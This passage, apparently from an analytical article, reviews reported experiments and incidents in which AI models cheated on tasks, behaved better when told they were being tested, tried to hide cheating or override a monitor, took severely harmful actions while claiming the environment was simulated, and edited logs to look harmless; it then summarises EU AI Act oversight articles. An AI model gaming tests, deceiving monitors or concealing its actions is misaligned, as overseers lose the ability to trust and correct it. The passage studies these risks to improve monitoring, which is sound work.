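An experiment at Anthropic shows that such a difference is possible. Researchers trained an early version of Opus 4.8 in a way that taught it to cheat for high scores. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the finding that the model cheated significantly less on impossible programming tasks when the instructions presented them as a test for cheating. In its reasoning, the model often explained that not cheating was the desired behaviour in such a test. Before this training, the same change in instructions made no significant difference to the model's behaviour. When the researchers said they would check for cheating,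 the trained model often tried to hide its cheating or override the monitor.

The researchers had trained this model to cheat, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary models do the same. There is some evidence from Mythos 5, a released model. When Anthropic questioned it about the incident with the malicious package, it was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. This evidence concerns what the model said afterwards, not how it acted during the task.

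Most of the evidence from the incidents concerns a different question, whether the models treated their surroundings as real. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers restarted its run from intermediate points with clearer evidence that the systems were real, its actions did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns from earlier points.

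Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true, so the 30% rate is weak evidence of what they would do on a real network.

None of this shows what a model "believes". Anthropic first said its models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. It later withdrew that conclusion because it had relied too heavily on the models' own written statements. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents. In the AISI case, however, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody challenged it in public. AISI could not say when the agent had recognised that it was acting in the real world.

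Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads the models' reasoning after the event, and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated and concluded that there was no real harm. A monitor that reads only the agent's account has the same weakness as two ship computers that share one faulty chart. AISI's alarm came from network traffic, which showed data leaving the building regardless of what the agent had written.

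Companies can also make monitoring harder to predict. In a passage thezvi quotes, Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring. Mythos 5 did not name those gaps when researchers asked it to guess the system's main weaknesses. Thezvi suggests giving every output some random chance of review, however harmless it looks. If an agent can't tell which sessions will be reviewed, it has no basis for behaving differently in the unreviewed ones, and the reviewed sample is again representative of its behavior.

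### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets oversight rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to choose job applicants, assess people's credit or help run critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to detect anomalies, override the output and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt the system "in a safe state". The invoice agent would meet the last condition only if it could stop without leaving a payment half recorded.

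Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lets developers achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but does not require any particular plan.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor each system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

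None of the three articles specifies how long a system may run when its overseer or classifier is unavailable. A company could reasonably treat a long outage as a reason to suspend use under Article 26, but it would have to set the time limit itself.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review. An agent that writes software or pays invoices will often fall outside the high-risk category. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so the duties would probably not have applied to most of the 2026 laboratory incidents even if they had been in force.
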